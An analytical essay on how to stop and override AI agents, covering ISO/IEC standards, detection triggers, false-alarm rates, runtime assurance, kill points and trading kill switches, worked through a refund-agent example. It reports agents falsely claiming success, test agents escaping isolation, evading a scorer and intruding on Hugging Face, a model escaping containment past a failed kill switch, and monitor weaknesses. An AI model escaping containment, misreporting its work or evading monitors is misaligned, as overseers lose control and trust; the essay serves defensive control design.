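Kavanagh (2026), in *You Achieved ISO42001 Certification. Welcome to the Start Line*, argues that AI governance is failing where compliance documents fall short of assurance about actual systems, and that the real work begins at certification. This seems right for stopping AI systems. A customer who wants to know whether a supplier can stop its agent would learn more from the certificate's scope, the statement of applicability and the latest test of the stop than from the certificate alone.

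There is a good case for leaving the decision to risk assessment. The standard covers everything from hospital equipment to email-sorting programs, and a misfiled email hardly justifies an emergency stop with trained staff on call. For some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, an ordinary stop would be dangerous. A universal requirement might also encourage companies to install a token button when a payment limit or a slower agent would do more good. In *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001*, an article from the British Standards Institution (BSI), Adams describes early adopters who want proportionate controls and expect some systems to need none.

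The argument depends on companies assessing risk well, and the same article gives reasons to doubt that they do. Adams reports that organisations struggle to quantify the risks they identify. Few have set up monitoring beyond what they already had, and some monitor their AI systems only ad hoc. A retailer that monitors this way does not know how long it would take to notice a fault, so it cannot calculate how much the fault would cost.

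These difficulties suggest that the standard should at least make organisations consider whether each AI system needs a stop, though they do not justify imposing the same stop on every system. ISO and IEC could add a 39th control to Annex A, under which an organisation would provide a means of halting or overriding each AI system. The owner of the email sorter could exclude the control with a sentence of justification. The retailer would have to explain in writing why its refund agent had no stop, and an auditor could challenge the explanation.

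### Controllability and the transfer of control

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) is the ISO document that deals most directly with intervention. It takes its definition of controllability from ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary that ISO/IEC 42001 also uses. In effect, its 34 pages expand on a single word in B.6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001. TS 8200 came out four months after ISO/IEC 42001, whose bibliography does not list it, so a company can obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification without having read it.

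A system is controllable, in this sense, if someone or something outside it can intervene in how it works. The system must be able to show its state to a controller (an authorised person or another external agent) and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The refund agent would fail the first condition if its dashboard lagged ten minutes behind its payments, and the second if it read new instructions only after clearing its queue.

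The controller acts through control points, the parts of a system's interface where someone can apply a control. They may be physical switches, software functions or components that receive signals. The set of points needed for a particular purpose is the span of control. To stop refunds, a supervisor's span of control might need to include both the switch that suspends payments and the function that cancels pending ones. The switch alone would not cancel refunds that are already pending.

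TS 8200 treats taking control as a separate step from using it. A transfer of control has two complementary parts. The new controller takes over a set of control points (engagement), and the old one releases them (disengagement). Engagement can include a confirmation that the transfer has taken place.

Suppose a monitoring program normally controls the refund agent and a supervisor takes over from it. If the program does not release the payment switch, it may turn payments back on after the supervisor has turned them off. If it releases the switch before the supervisor is ready, nobody is in control for a while. Even after the transfer is complete, the agent keeps paying refunds until the supervisor tells it to stop. A 30-second transfer would cost up to $800 before the stop began.

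For this reason, designers need to consider the handover as well as the stop. ISO/IEC recommends designing the transfer carefully to reduce uncertainty on both sides. For example, the supervisor may not know which payments are in progress, and the agent may receive conflicting commands. Ideally, the transfer stays within reasonable limits of time and complexity and causes little interruption, but the designer has to choose the actual time limit. TS 8200 also covers the cost of a transfer and ways to test whether control is effective.

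TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to "unwanted consequences or loss of control", which is stricter than a definition based on acceptable risk. Every other state is unsafe, including any state that is uncertain. If the retailer cannot tell whether a second copy of the agent is still running, it should therefore treat the system as unsafe even if no payments are visible. TS 8200 also describes an "out of control state", in which a system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions because of, for example, a broken connection, a lack of computing resources or a security problem. Sending the agent a message to stop would not work in that state, but revoking its payment credentials would, provided that the payment provider enforces the change.

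The distinction between safety and successful operation is harder to apply, because ISO/IEC's definition treats unwanted consequences as evidence of an unsafe state, and whoever applies it has to decide whose unwanted consequences count. ISO/IEC gives the example of an AI system that wrongly predicts a credit risk and blocks a loan. The system has failed to operate as specified, but this does not mean that it has entered an unsafe state. The lender might agree, while an applicant who needed the money would probably call the refusal an unwanted consequence.

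TS 8200 also advises designers to identify a system's states during design, but acknowledges that they can't determine every possible output of a deep learning model beforehand, so unidentified states can always exist. When a system fails to reach the state its controller wants, it can return to its original state and then retry or stay there. This is sensible for many changes but a poor default for a stop, because if the refund agent fails to shut down, it goes back to paying refunds. A stop needs a fallback that leads away from normal operation, such as letting the payment credentials expire.

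TS 8200 covers reversal only briefly. It warns that a system can change its surroundings irreversibly, and advises particular care in areas such as manufacturing and materials processing.

### Related standards and the European adoption

Other ISO documents cover the same subject in less detail. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024), a French study, describes the approach of ISO/IEC TR 24368, a technical report on ethical and societal concerns. In that report, human control over technology is meant to keep important decisions subject to human review. It involves having a qualified person in the loop, for example to authorise automated decisions, and thinking critically about whether, when and how to delegate decisions to AI. For the refund agent, that could mean requiring a person's approval for payments over $200.

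ISO/IEC 38507 is written for boards and other governing bodies. According to Unified Compliance, a catalogue of compliance requirements, the standard advises them to set up oversight suited to the organisation's AI risks and to direct managers to keep automated systems within acceptable bounds. This could help the retailer whose late shift has a stop button but no authority to use it, since the board can assign that authority.

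ISO and IEC are preparing ISO/IEC 42105, which will extend TS 8200 with fuller guidance on how people monitor and control AI systems. It was a committee draft in April 2025, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The Serbian standards institute's entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) shows that the draft reached its international ballot on November 24, 2025. Germany's consultation on the text, listed as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), ran until February 16, 2026. The standard seems not to have been published by early December 2026. Because ISO/IEC 42105 will be a guidance document, it is unlikely to make the suggestions in Annex B mandatory.

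CEN, the European standards committee, approved ISO/IEC 42001 without modification on March 13, 2026, according to the Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). CEN's members had until September 2026 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Because the text is the same, European adoption adds no requirement for a stop and does not strengthen the weak guidance on override.

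A separate European draft on human oversight may go further. BSI issued *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) for comment on July 30, 2026, and says it will contain requirements as well as guidance. The draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

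## Detecting a fault early enough to act

The earlier loss estimate for the refund agent counted the time to detect a fault and the time to stop. If a person has to confirm the fault before ordering a stop, the time to decide counts as well. Leaving aside work in progress,

harm = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect)

Suppose the retailer has no automatic monitor, and a faulty update makes its agent get every refund wrong. A supervisor notices after 12 minutes, spends five minutes checking that the problem is real, and orders a stop that takes one minute. At 20 refunds a minute, the agent pays 360 wrong refunds in those 18 minutes. At $80 each, they total $28,800, and refunds still in progress at that point could add about $800.

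Detection is the longest delay, so shortening it would save the most. Detecting the fault in six minutes would save $9,600, while a stop that worked in 30 seconds would save $800.

A cap limits the loss directly. If the payment system blocks payment after 100 suspect refunds, the retailer loses at most $8,000, however long anyone takes to notice the fault. A cap of 100 on all refunds would be reached in five minutes on an ordinary day, so the retailer could count only refunds for which the warehouse has no record of returned goods. These are rare in normal trade and mostly concern lost parcels.

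Even organisations with far more resources than the retailer take time to detect faults and decide what to do. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the AI company OpenAI has a monitor that reviews its internal coding agents' work within 30 minutes of completion. Thirty minutes of wrong refunds would cost the retailer $48,000. In August 2026, OpenAI announced stricter controls in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, these controls require OpenAI to halt a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This limits the time to decide and makes stopping the default. Close monitoring takes a lot of computing power, though. The headline figure in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*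 is a fifth of computing power.

### Kinds of trigger

A hard limit on amount or rate triggers when the value crosses a set threshold, whatever the cause. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent that diagnoses faults in a safety-critical setting. The agent can act on equipment only through reversible commands with capped values, and a validator checks each command first. Hard limits miss any harm that stays below them. If the retailer's cap resets every midnight, an agent can pay 99 wrong refunds a day, at a cost of $7,920, without reaching the cap. Ten copies of the agent with separate caps could pay 1,000 wrong refunds between them.

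A system can also check whether it is still operating in the conditions its designers intended, as the mine drone does when it loses its signal. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for grasping space debris. Engineers monitored it against requirements such as touching the object in the right place, and the monitors caught faults the engineers had injected. The tests also showed that hardware limits interfered with some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. For the refund agent, the intended conditions might include a working connection to the order database and a currency it has handled before. This check would miss the faulty update, which goes wrong in ordinary conditions.

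Statistical drift is a change in the overall pattern of results that may be too small to notice in any single decision. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a simple way to detect it, now known as the cumulative sum. Suppose 2% of refunds, or 0.4 a minute, normally have no matching return, and a fault raises this to 5%, or one a minute. Each minute, the monitor adds the number of unmatched refunds to a score and subtracts 0.7, with zero as the minimum score. In normal trade the score stays low. After the fault it rises by about 0.3 a minute and reaches an alarm level of 6 in about 20 minutes, by which time the agent has paid about 12 extra wrong refunds, worth $960. An alarm level of 12 would make false alarms much rarer but take about twice as long to reach.

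A drift monitor is too slow to catch a single disastrous action, and it can mistake a harmless change for a fault. If trade doubles before Christmas, the normal number of unmatched refunds rises to 0.8 a minute, and the score climbs although nothing is wrong. Scoring each refund instead of each minute avoids this. Similarly, *Bistable by Construction* (2026) finds that when monitors that track an agent's state are calibrated to clock time, no setting lets them identify when to intervene at the pace agents act.

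Anomaly detectors flag behaviour that looks unusual or dangerous, even if nobody has written a specific rule for it. For AI agents, the detector is often another language model that reads each proposed action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that checks the actions of the company's coding agent before they run. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Error rates depend heavily on the cases tested. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the same product missed 81% of unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of legitimate ones.

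A detector also has to fire at the right time. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 216 runs by coding agents, half of which contained a violation at a known step. A set of 847 text-matching rules flagged 86% of the bad runs, but only 23% of those alarms came within three steps of the violation, about what random timing would achieve. Most came before the agent had done anything wrong. A language model flagged 95% of the bad runs, 89% of them within three steps. It did worst on privilege escalation, in which an agent gives itself more access than its task requires. Language models generated the runs, so live agents may be harder to monitor.

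Anomaly detectors miss harm that looks ordinary, and an agent's account of its work can make a failure look like a success. In some of the test settings in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents claimed success in almost half of the tasks they had failed. Language models were poor at detecting these false claims, and the paper recommends checking the state of the system directly when the stakes are high. The retailer should therefore compare payments with warehouse records and give little weight to the agent's messages. Some failures emerge only over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests had missed and that appeared when staff used a long-running model. The company paused access and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

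Reports from people can reveal harm that no instrument measures, such as a rude or confusing refusal. But they tend to be slow, and they depend on who has a reason to complain. A customer who is wrongly denied a refund will probably write in, while one who receives $80 by mistake may keep quiet.

People are also unreliable when they have to check every action. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for permission. Only 13.6% rejected it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

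### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 99% of faulty actions and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones, and one action in 10,000 is faulty. In a million actions, 100 are faulty and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal actions. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are for faulty actions.

The refund agent pays 28,800 refunds in 24 hours, so this detector would raise about 288 false alarms a day, or one every five minutes. If each takes five minutes to check, the retailer needs somebody checking alarms 24 hours a day. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors based on language models, warns that false alarms can overwhelm the people who oversee a system. It scores monitors by the share of bad behaviour they miss and the share of good behaviour they flag. Neither figure shows what share of alarms are correct, because that also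 depends on how common faults are.

| Detector | Faulty cases flagged | Normal cases flagged | Frequency of faults | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 99% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Text-matching rules tested by Felicia and colleagues | 86% | 78% | 8.1% | 9% |
| Language model tested by Felicia and colleagues | 95% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 60% |
| The same language model | 95% | 5.6% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
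| Classifier described by Anthropic | 83% | 0.4% | 1 in 10,000 | 2% |

The 8.1% frequency comes from a larger set of test runs that Felicia and colleagues assembled. The rows for 1 in 10,000 use the published error rates for the rarer faults in the example.

A second check can remove many false alarms, but it can also dismiss real faults. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier wrongly flags 8.5% of normal actions and misses 6.6% of cases where the agent overstepped. The second stage, which re-examines only the flagged actions, cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

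Several alarms close together are much stronger evidence of a fault than a single alarm. With the detector in the example, five false alarms would occur in the same minute by chance about once in 500 days, whereas a fault that made every refund wrong would produce five alarms in about 15 seconds. The 500-day figure assumes that false alarms are independent. They would not be if, for instance, a product recall caused hundreds of unusual but valid claims at once.

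### Which triggers may act alone

An automatic stop makes sense when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the alarm is right, H is the harm that would occur while a person decided, and C is the cost of stopping needlessly. Suppose an alarm has a 1% chance of being right and, if it is, every refund is wrong. Five minutes of deciding would then cost $8,000, so stopping at once saves $80 on average. It is worthwhile only if a needless stop costs less than about $80. Stopping the whole service probably costs more than that, especially if it happens every five minutes.

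A breach of a hard limit can usually stop the system automatically, because the breach is unambiguous and the retailer has already decided how much loss it will accept. So can a cluster of alarms or a lost connection to the order database, which the agent needs to check claims. A single anomaly, a slow drift or one customer's complaint should trigger an alert to a person. In case nobody responds, the retailer could copy OpenAI's default with a shorter deadline and suspend payments after three minutes.

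While the person decides, even a weak alarm can justify holding the one refund that caused it, because a short delay to one payment does little harm. Anthropic takes this approach with its coding agent. A classifier blocks the individual action and returns the reason to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and calls a person. If no person is available, it ends the process.

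### Automatic override and the Simplex architecture

Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot simply stop when a trigger fires. Runtime assurance handles these cases by monitoring the system as it runs and automatically overriding the AI. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using simplicity to control complexity* (2001). It combines a complex controller that performs well but cannot be fully verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the simple controller only has to maintain or restore safety.

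The monitor must switch while the simple controller can still recover. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, demonstrate this with a pendulum that a neural network balances upright. Two angles and their speeds make up the pendulum's state, x. A fixed matrix, P, turns them into a single number, xᵀPx, which is 0 at perfect balance. Below 1, the pendulum is within a region from which the engineers expect the simple controller to recover. The switching rule is:

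- Switch to the simple controller when xᵀPx ≥ 1.
- Return to the neural network only when xᵀPx < 0.1.

The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching back and forth. The monitor runs every two milliseconds, but in principle one bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor should therefore test the predicted next state. They left the prediction out because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. The problem never arose in their experiments.

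Their second test used a wheeled robot with a top speed of about three metres per second. When somebody threw a box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. At top speed the robot would travel up to 30 centimetres in that time, before it began to brake.

The recoverable region is often the hardest part to work out. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) groups the ways of determining it into formulas prepared in advance, proofs computed during operation, and fixed approximations of the region. Each balances computing time against caution.

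An overly cautious safety layer overrides the AI needlessly. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a simulated self-driving car that failed to detect a stationary obstacle. Without a safety layer, the car crashed in all ten runs. With a simple, verified obstacle detector that could apply the brakes, it never crashed. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the unprotected car finished every route, but a car with the older version of this design often braked needlessly and finished only 10%. With a new version, which also used the AI's lane detection, the car finished 70% and still had no collisions. The results assume working sensors and correct lane detection.

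Bansal and colleagues prove that a safety layer can use AI output and keep its original guarantee if the function producing that output is independent of the one the layer checks. They rule out using anything that feeds into the checked function, because one error could then make both the AI and its monitor wrong.

### Why software agents are harder

Engineers can calculate when a pendulum is close to falling because it obeys known equations, but no such equations describe an agent that can write code, send messages and move money. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) notes that conventional safety layers usually enforce formal limits on a system's state, whereas an agent managing cloud infrastructure can make mistakes of meaning. For example, a command to delete a database is well formed whether the database is obsolete or in use. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026)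 considers it an open question how to adapt such safety methods to agents based on language models.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, make the problem manageable by restricting it. They describe the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files, and give it a fixed list of actions, one of which is to halt. They then calculate the greatest probability that any agent could cause irreversible harm within k steps:

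Vₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₖ₋₁(s′)

Here s is the current situation, s′ is a possible next one, and P is the probability of moving from one to the other. V is 1 once the harm has occurred and 0 once the agent has halted. Since nobody knows P exactly, the method uses the worst values consistent with logs of past runs. It then forbids actions until the probability of harm from the starting point is within a chosen limit.

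The resulting filter was tested on a simulated file system with seven controllers, six of them based on language models. About 30% of runs included a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the share of runs in which harm occurred ranged from 0% to 84.7%, depending on the controller. With it, no harm occurred in 1,050 runs. One small model also completed more of its tasks with the filter, 38.7% instead of 3.3%, because the filter blocked a premature step and the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

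The guarantee depends on engineers choosing the right facts, listing every action and its possible results, and providing a halt that is always safe. An open-ended agent may break all three conditions. It can write a program that does something not on the list, or halt after moving only half the customer records. Other proposals have less supporting evidence. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) outlines a safe-stop protocol for agents that draws on runtime assurance, but reports no implementation or test.

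The refund agent's task is narrow enough that a simple controller can take over. The agent is the complex controller, and the simple one is a fixed rule that pays small claims once the warehouse has scanned the goods and sends all other claims to staff. If the retailer will accept a loss of up to $5,000, the monitor has to switch to the fixed rule before losses reach that limit. The agent pays out another $800 during a 30-second switch, and refunds already in progress add $800 more, so the monitor should switch when suspect refunds reach $3,400. It should count them from the warehouse's scans rather than the agent's summaries, because the update that caused the wrong refunds might also make them look valid.

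## Halting a running system

Handing the refund queue to a fixed rule does little good if the agent keeps issuing refunds in the background. To halt the agent, the retailer has to act on at least one of the parts that keep it running, some of which belong to other companies. The agent's program sends the model the details of a refund request, and the model returns a proposed action. The program carries out the action through a tool, such as the payment provider's service, and sends the result back to the model. This cycle repeats until the refund is complete. A stop can interrupt it at any of six points.

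| Place | Who usually controls it | When the stop takes effect | What may keep running | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's session | The company running the agent, or the platform that hosts it | Between steps, or within seconds if the system kills the program | Sub-agents, other sessions and commands already sent | Little beyond the task in hand |
| Task queue and sub-agents | Whoever runs the software that hands out the work | At once for waiting tasks, later for those under way | Sub-agents that nobody has listed | Every request in the queue |
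| Credentials and tool permissions | The company's administrators, or the tool's owner | At the next call, or when a cached permission expires | The agent itself, and anything the tool has already accepted | Other programs that share the credentials |
| Network access | The company's network staff, or its cloud provider | Within seconds for new connections, though open ones may persist | Work on the same machine, and requests that have already left | Monitoring and remote repair |
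| The model service | The model's provider, though the company can stop calling it | At the next request to the model | Programs that the agent has already started | Every product that uses the same account or model |
| Computing hardware | The data centre or cloud provider | Almost at once | Copies on other machines | Everything else on the machine, and any unsaved records |

Ending the session is the least disruptive way to halt a running system. Designers can also make a session end automatically by limiting its steps, time or spending. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades released agents on 40 engineering capabilities, one of which is that a run cannot continue without limit. It assessed 30 public agents from code and documentation alone. Seventeen earned one stripe out of a possible seven, one earned two, and the other 12 could not be graded because the judges had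 not seen the necessary files. Without evidence from actual runs, no agent could earn more than two stripes. Code and documentation can't establish whether an agent would stop, so the low grades don't mean that these agents would fail to do so.

Revoking the refund agent's permission to make payments is enough to stop it from moving money. An agent that can write and run its own code is harder to stop this way, because it may reach the same result through a different tool. If staff issue refunds through the same account as the agent, revoking the account's permissions also stops staff from issuing refunds.

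Cutting the network stops an agent from reaching anything beyond its own machine, if the block covers every way out. In August 2026, OpenAI described new network controls for its research systems, designed so that one compromised workload could not by itself open a route to the internet. A month later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model got out of a restricted training environment after finding a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and the company's kill switch failed. If the agent's logs travel over the same connection, a network block also cuts off the retailer's view of the agent when the retailer most needs it.

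The model service usually belongs to another company. The retailer can stop sending it requests, and the provider can refuse them, but closing the retailer's whole account also shuts down the retailer's customer-service chatbot. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to act when it withdrew its two models in June 2026. That was a deadline for complying with a government order, so it is weak evidence of how fast a provider could act in an emergency. A model whose weights anyone can download has no central service to switch off, so each company that runs a copy has to stop its own.

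Switching off the hardware is fast, but it can also interrupt other companies' work, leave records half-written and destroy evidence of what went wrong. An automatic system may then start the same agent on another machine. Isolating sessions from each other makes this kind of stop more precise. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), has a companion report on managing AI agents that gives Tencent Cloud's Agent Runtime as an example. Agent Runtime runs each session in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that the operator can delete without affecting the others. Ending the session also clears its memory, which prevents corrupted memory from carrying over to the next session but means that investigators will need logs stored elsewhere.

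### What a stop can leave running

A stop can appear to have worked when it has reached only part of the system. One common cause is a cached permission. When the refund agent signs in, an identity service checks its account and issues a token, a digital pass that other services accept for a set period. Many services check only that the token is genuine and unexpired, so they can still accept it after the account has been disabled.

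Suppose the token lasts an hour and an administrator disables the agent's account five minutes after the token is issued. The agent can keep paying refunds for another 55 minutes, while the administrator's screen shows the account as disabled. In that time, the agent can pay 1,100 refunds worth $88,000.

Cloud providers document how long credentials last and some ways to cut them off sooner. Microsoft's guidance for its Entra identity service has long given a default token life of 60 to 90 minutes. Entra can also notify participating services that an account is no longer valid, although the notice may take up to 15 minutes. Amazon Web Services lets an administrator add a rule that refuses any request made with credentials issued before a chosen moment. The one-minute payment credential described earlier avoids most of the problem, because the agent could pay out at most $1,600 before the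 credential expired. However, the renewal service must work continuously, or refunds stop even when there is no reason to halt them.

Sub-agents cause a similar problem. Suppose the refund agent divides its work among four sub-agents, each paying five refunds a minute. If a supervisor kills only the main agent, the four may carry on as orphans, paying out $1,600 a minute between them. It is safer to block the creation of new sub-agents first, then end the existing ones, then count again. Otherwise, a sub-agent could start another after the supervisor has listed the ones to kill.

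Designers can make a system with sub-agents easier to halt by having each sub-agent check every few seconds that its parent is still running and shut down if it gets no answer. The program around the sub-agent should make this check, since the model might skip it. Limits on delegation also help by capping the number of sub-agents that can be left running without a parent, though they don't stop any of them. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic's Managed Agents framework limits both how many levels deep agents can delegate and how many can run at once in a session. The companion report leaves to future work how to retire agents, including how to end their sub-agents and background tasks safely.

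None of these measures can stop requests that the agent has already sent to other firms. The payment provider may be processing a refund, a courier may have an order to collect a parcel, and another company's agent may be acting on a message. The retailer has to ask each firm to cancel, so it needs a record of what the agent sent and the reference number that each firm gave in return.

A deliberate delay makes this much easier. If the provider collected the retailer's refunds and sent them once an hour, up to 1,200 refunds, worth $96,000, could still be unsent when the supervisor ordered a stop, and the retailer could cancel them all. Customers would wait up to an hour longer for their money, but few would notice.

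### Why the stop must not depend on the model

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop, which is often enough if the agent is working properly. But the message is only more text for the model to interpret, along with its original instructions and whatever customers have written. The program may not deliver the message until the current step is over. A model that has misinterpreted its task may also misinterpret the message, and an attacker who has hijacked the agent through a customer's email can include an instruction to ignore any message to stop.

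An agent with a goal has some reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't reach the goal afterwards. Bengio and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable agent may therefore resist or circumvent shutdown. Their interruptibility principle requires that the agent be unable to tamper with the means of stopping it.

An incident in July 2026 gives some support to the concern. According to Perez, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, reached the open internet and tried to evade the automated scorer. Seven hundred of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and its defences worked because they did not depend on the agents or on OpenAI. OpenAI traced the intrusion to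 its own agents four days later. The incident does not show that the agents would have resisted a shutdown order, since they were evading isolation and a scorer. But a stop that relied on the agents staying inside the test environment would have failed.

To check whether a stop is independent, designers can imagine that an attacker chooses every word the model produces. The stop still works if the payment provider refuses the refund agent's credentials. A stop may not work if the agent has to close its own session or can edit the file that contains the stop setting. A separate monitor offers little protection if the agent has administrator rights over the cloud account in which the monitor runs.

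Bengio and colleagues advise developers to build shutdown and override as system-level privileges, outside the agent's reasoning loop. They cite Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, whose case study of the open-source agent OpenClaw recommends putting kill switches on a separate control plane, the layer of software that manages the agent. Huawei applies the same idea to phones. Its security policy for the HarmonyOS operating system forbids agents from disabling the "back" key or the functions that end a process, because disabling either could trap the user.

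The agent's cooperation is still useful as long as the stop does not depend on it. Unix-family operating systems have long had two signals for ending a program. The program can catch the first and try to save its work, but it cannot catch or ignore the second. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software in the cloud, sends the first signal, waits 30 seconds by default, and sends the second if the program is still running.

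This resembles a category 1 stop and has the same weakness if an attacker has hijacked the agent. The retailer can get most of the benefit at little risk by blocking new payments at the provider before giving the agent its 30 seconds to update the accounts.

### From throttling to termination

A stop need not go all the way at once. Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers provide a series of steps, from throttling and pausing through isolation to termination, and that the organisation using the agent decide how severe an anomaly must be to trigger each. They also want operators to be able to redirect an agent in the middle of a task without abandoning the rest of the work, as users of Anthropic's Claude Code can. For the refund agent, the steps might be these:

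- Throttling cuts the rate from 20 refunds a minute to five, so the agent pays out $400 a minute while somebody looks into the alarm.
- Pausing stops new work but keeps the session and its credentials, ready for a restart.
- Isolation removes the agent's access to payments and the network but leaves its program and memory intact for investigators.
- Termination ends every session and sub-agent and revokes their credentials permanently.

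Throttling and pausing are forms of suspension, while termination is a halt. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, an example in the companion report, has a similar "containment ladder". It first limits how often the agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and in critical cases activates a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover.

Graduated steps are useful mainly because they let operators act on weak alarms. Most alarms about rare faults are false, and a retailer that could only shut down its agent or leave it running would have to ignore nearly all of them. Throttling the agent during a check, which might take three minutes, would delay customers only briefly. If the alarm was correct and every refund was wrong, the loss in those minutes would be $1,200 instead of $4,800.

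The approach works badly for an agent that can do great harm in one action. A limit of five commands a minute does not help if the first command deletes the customer database. Working through the steps in order also takes time, so operators need permission to go straight to termination.

Support for the principle comes mostly from policies, product documents and proposed frameworks. These show that developers and regulators in several countries have reached similar designs, but not how often those designs stop an agent that is trying to continue. The companion report's controls address compromised, misused or malfunctioning agents. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave aside agents that work exactly as engineered and effectively pursue the wrong goals, although these would have the strongest reason to resist being stopped.

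### Knight Capital and kill functionality in trading

Runaway software was a problem in securities trading well before AI agents existed. On August 1, 2012, an automated order router at the American brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). No AI made the router's decisions, but people who run AI agents would recognize the firm's difficulty in stopping it.

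The router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth, which still contained an old, unused function. A setting in the new orders happened to reactivate that function. The function no longer kept track of how many shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders after filling the customer's. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

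The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and none to guide staff through a serious incident. Many of the unwanted trades ended up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block an order. The technology team therefore tried to diagnose the fault while the router continued to trade.

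In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the setting that activated the old function, so those servers began to malfunction like the eighth. Staff had rolled back the code when they needed to halt the system. A rollback requires a correct diagnosis, but disconnecting a router from the market only requires knowing that it is doing damage. The retailer's supervisor could make the same mistake by restoring last week's refund agent while this week's is still issuing refunds.

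The European Union requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to have "kill functionality". Under Article 12 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, a firm must be able, as an emergency measure, to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues to which it connects. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order, so that it can cancel orders selectively. The firm's compliance staff must have direct access to the kill functionality or be able at all times to contact someone who does.

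Article 12 requires the firm to withdraw orders still pending on other firms' systems. This can't undo completed trades, and Knight's router completed over 4 million of them. Cancelling orders would also have achieved little while the router was still producing new ones. To limit new orders, another provision of the regulation requires the system to disable itself after an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

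A companion regulation of 2017 gave trading venues their own kill function, which a venue could use to cancel a member's orders when the member was technically unable to delete them. Cancellation then did not depend on the faulty firm's equipment. The retailer could similarly ask its payment provider for a telephone number that staff can call to freeze all its pending refunds, even when none of the retailer's own systems respond.

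### OpenAI's 35-second halt

AI developers have begun to publish figures on halting their own systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs that use the company's models, such as training, testing and data processing. The system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), explains the mechanism. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, either raises an alert or suspends the job. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The model in training has no part in the decision, so the design meets the requirement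 for independence.

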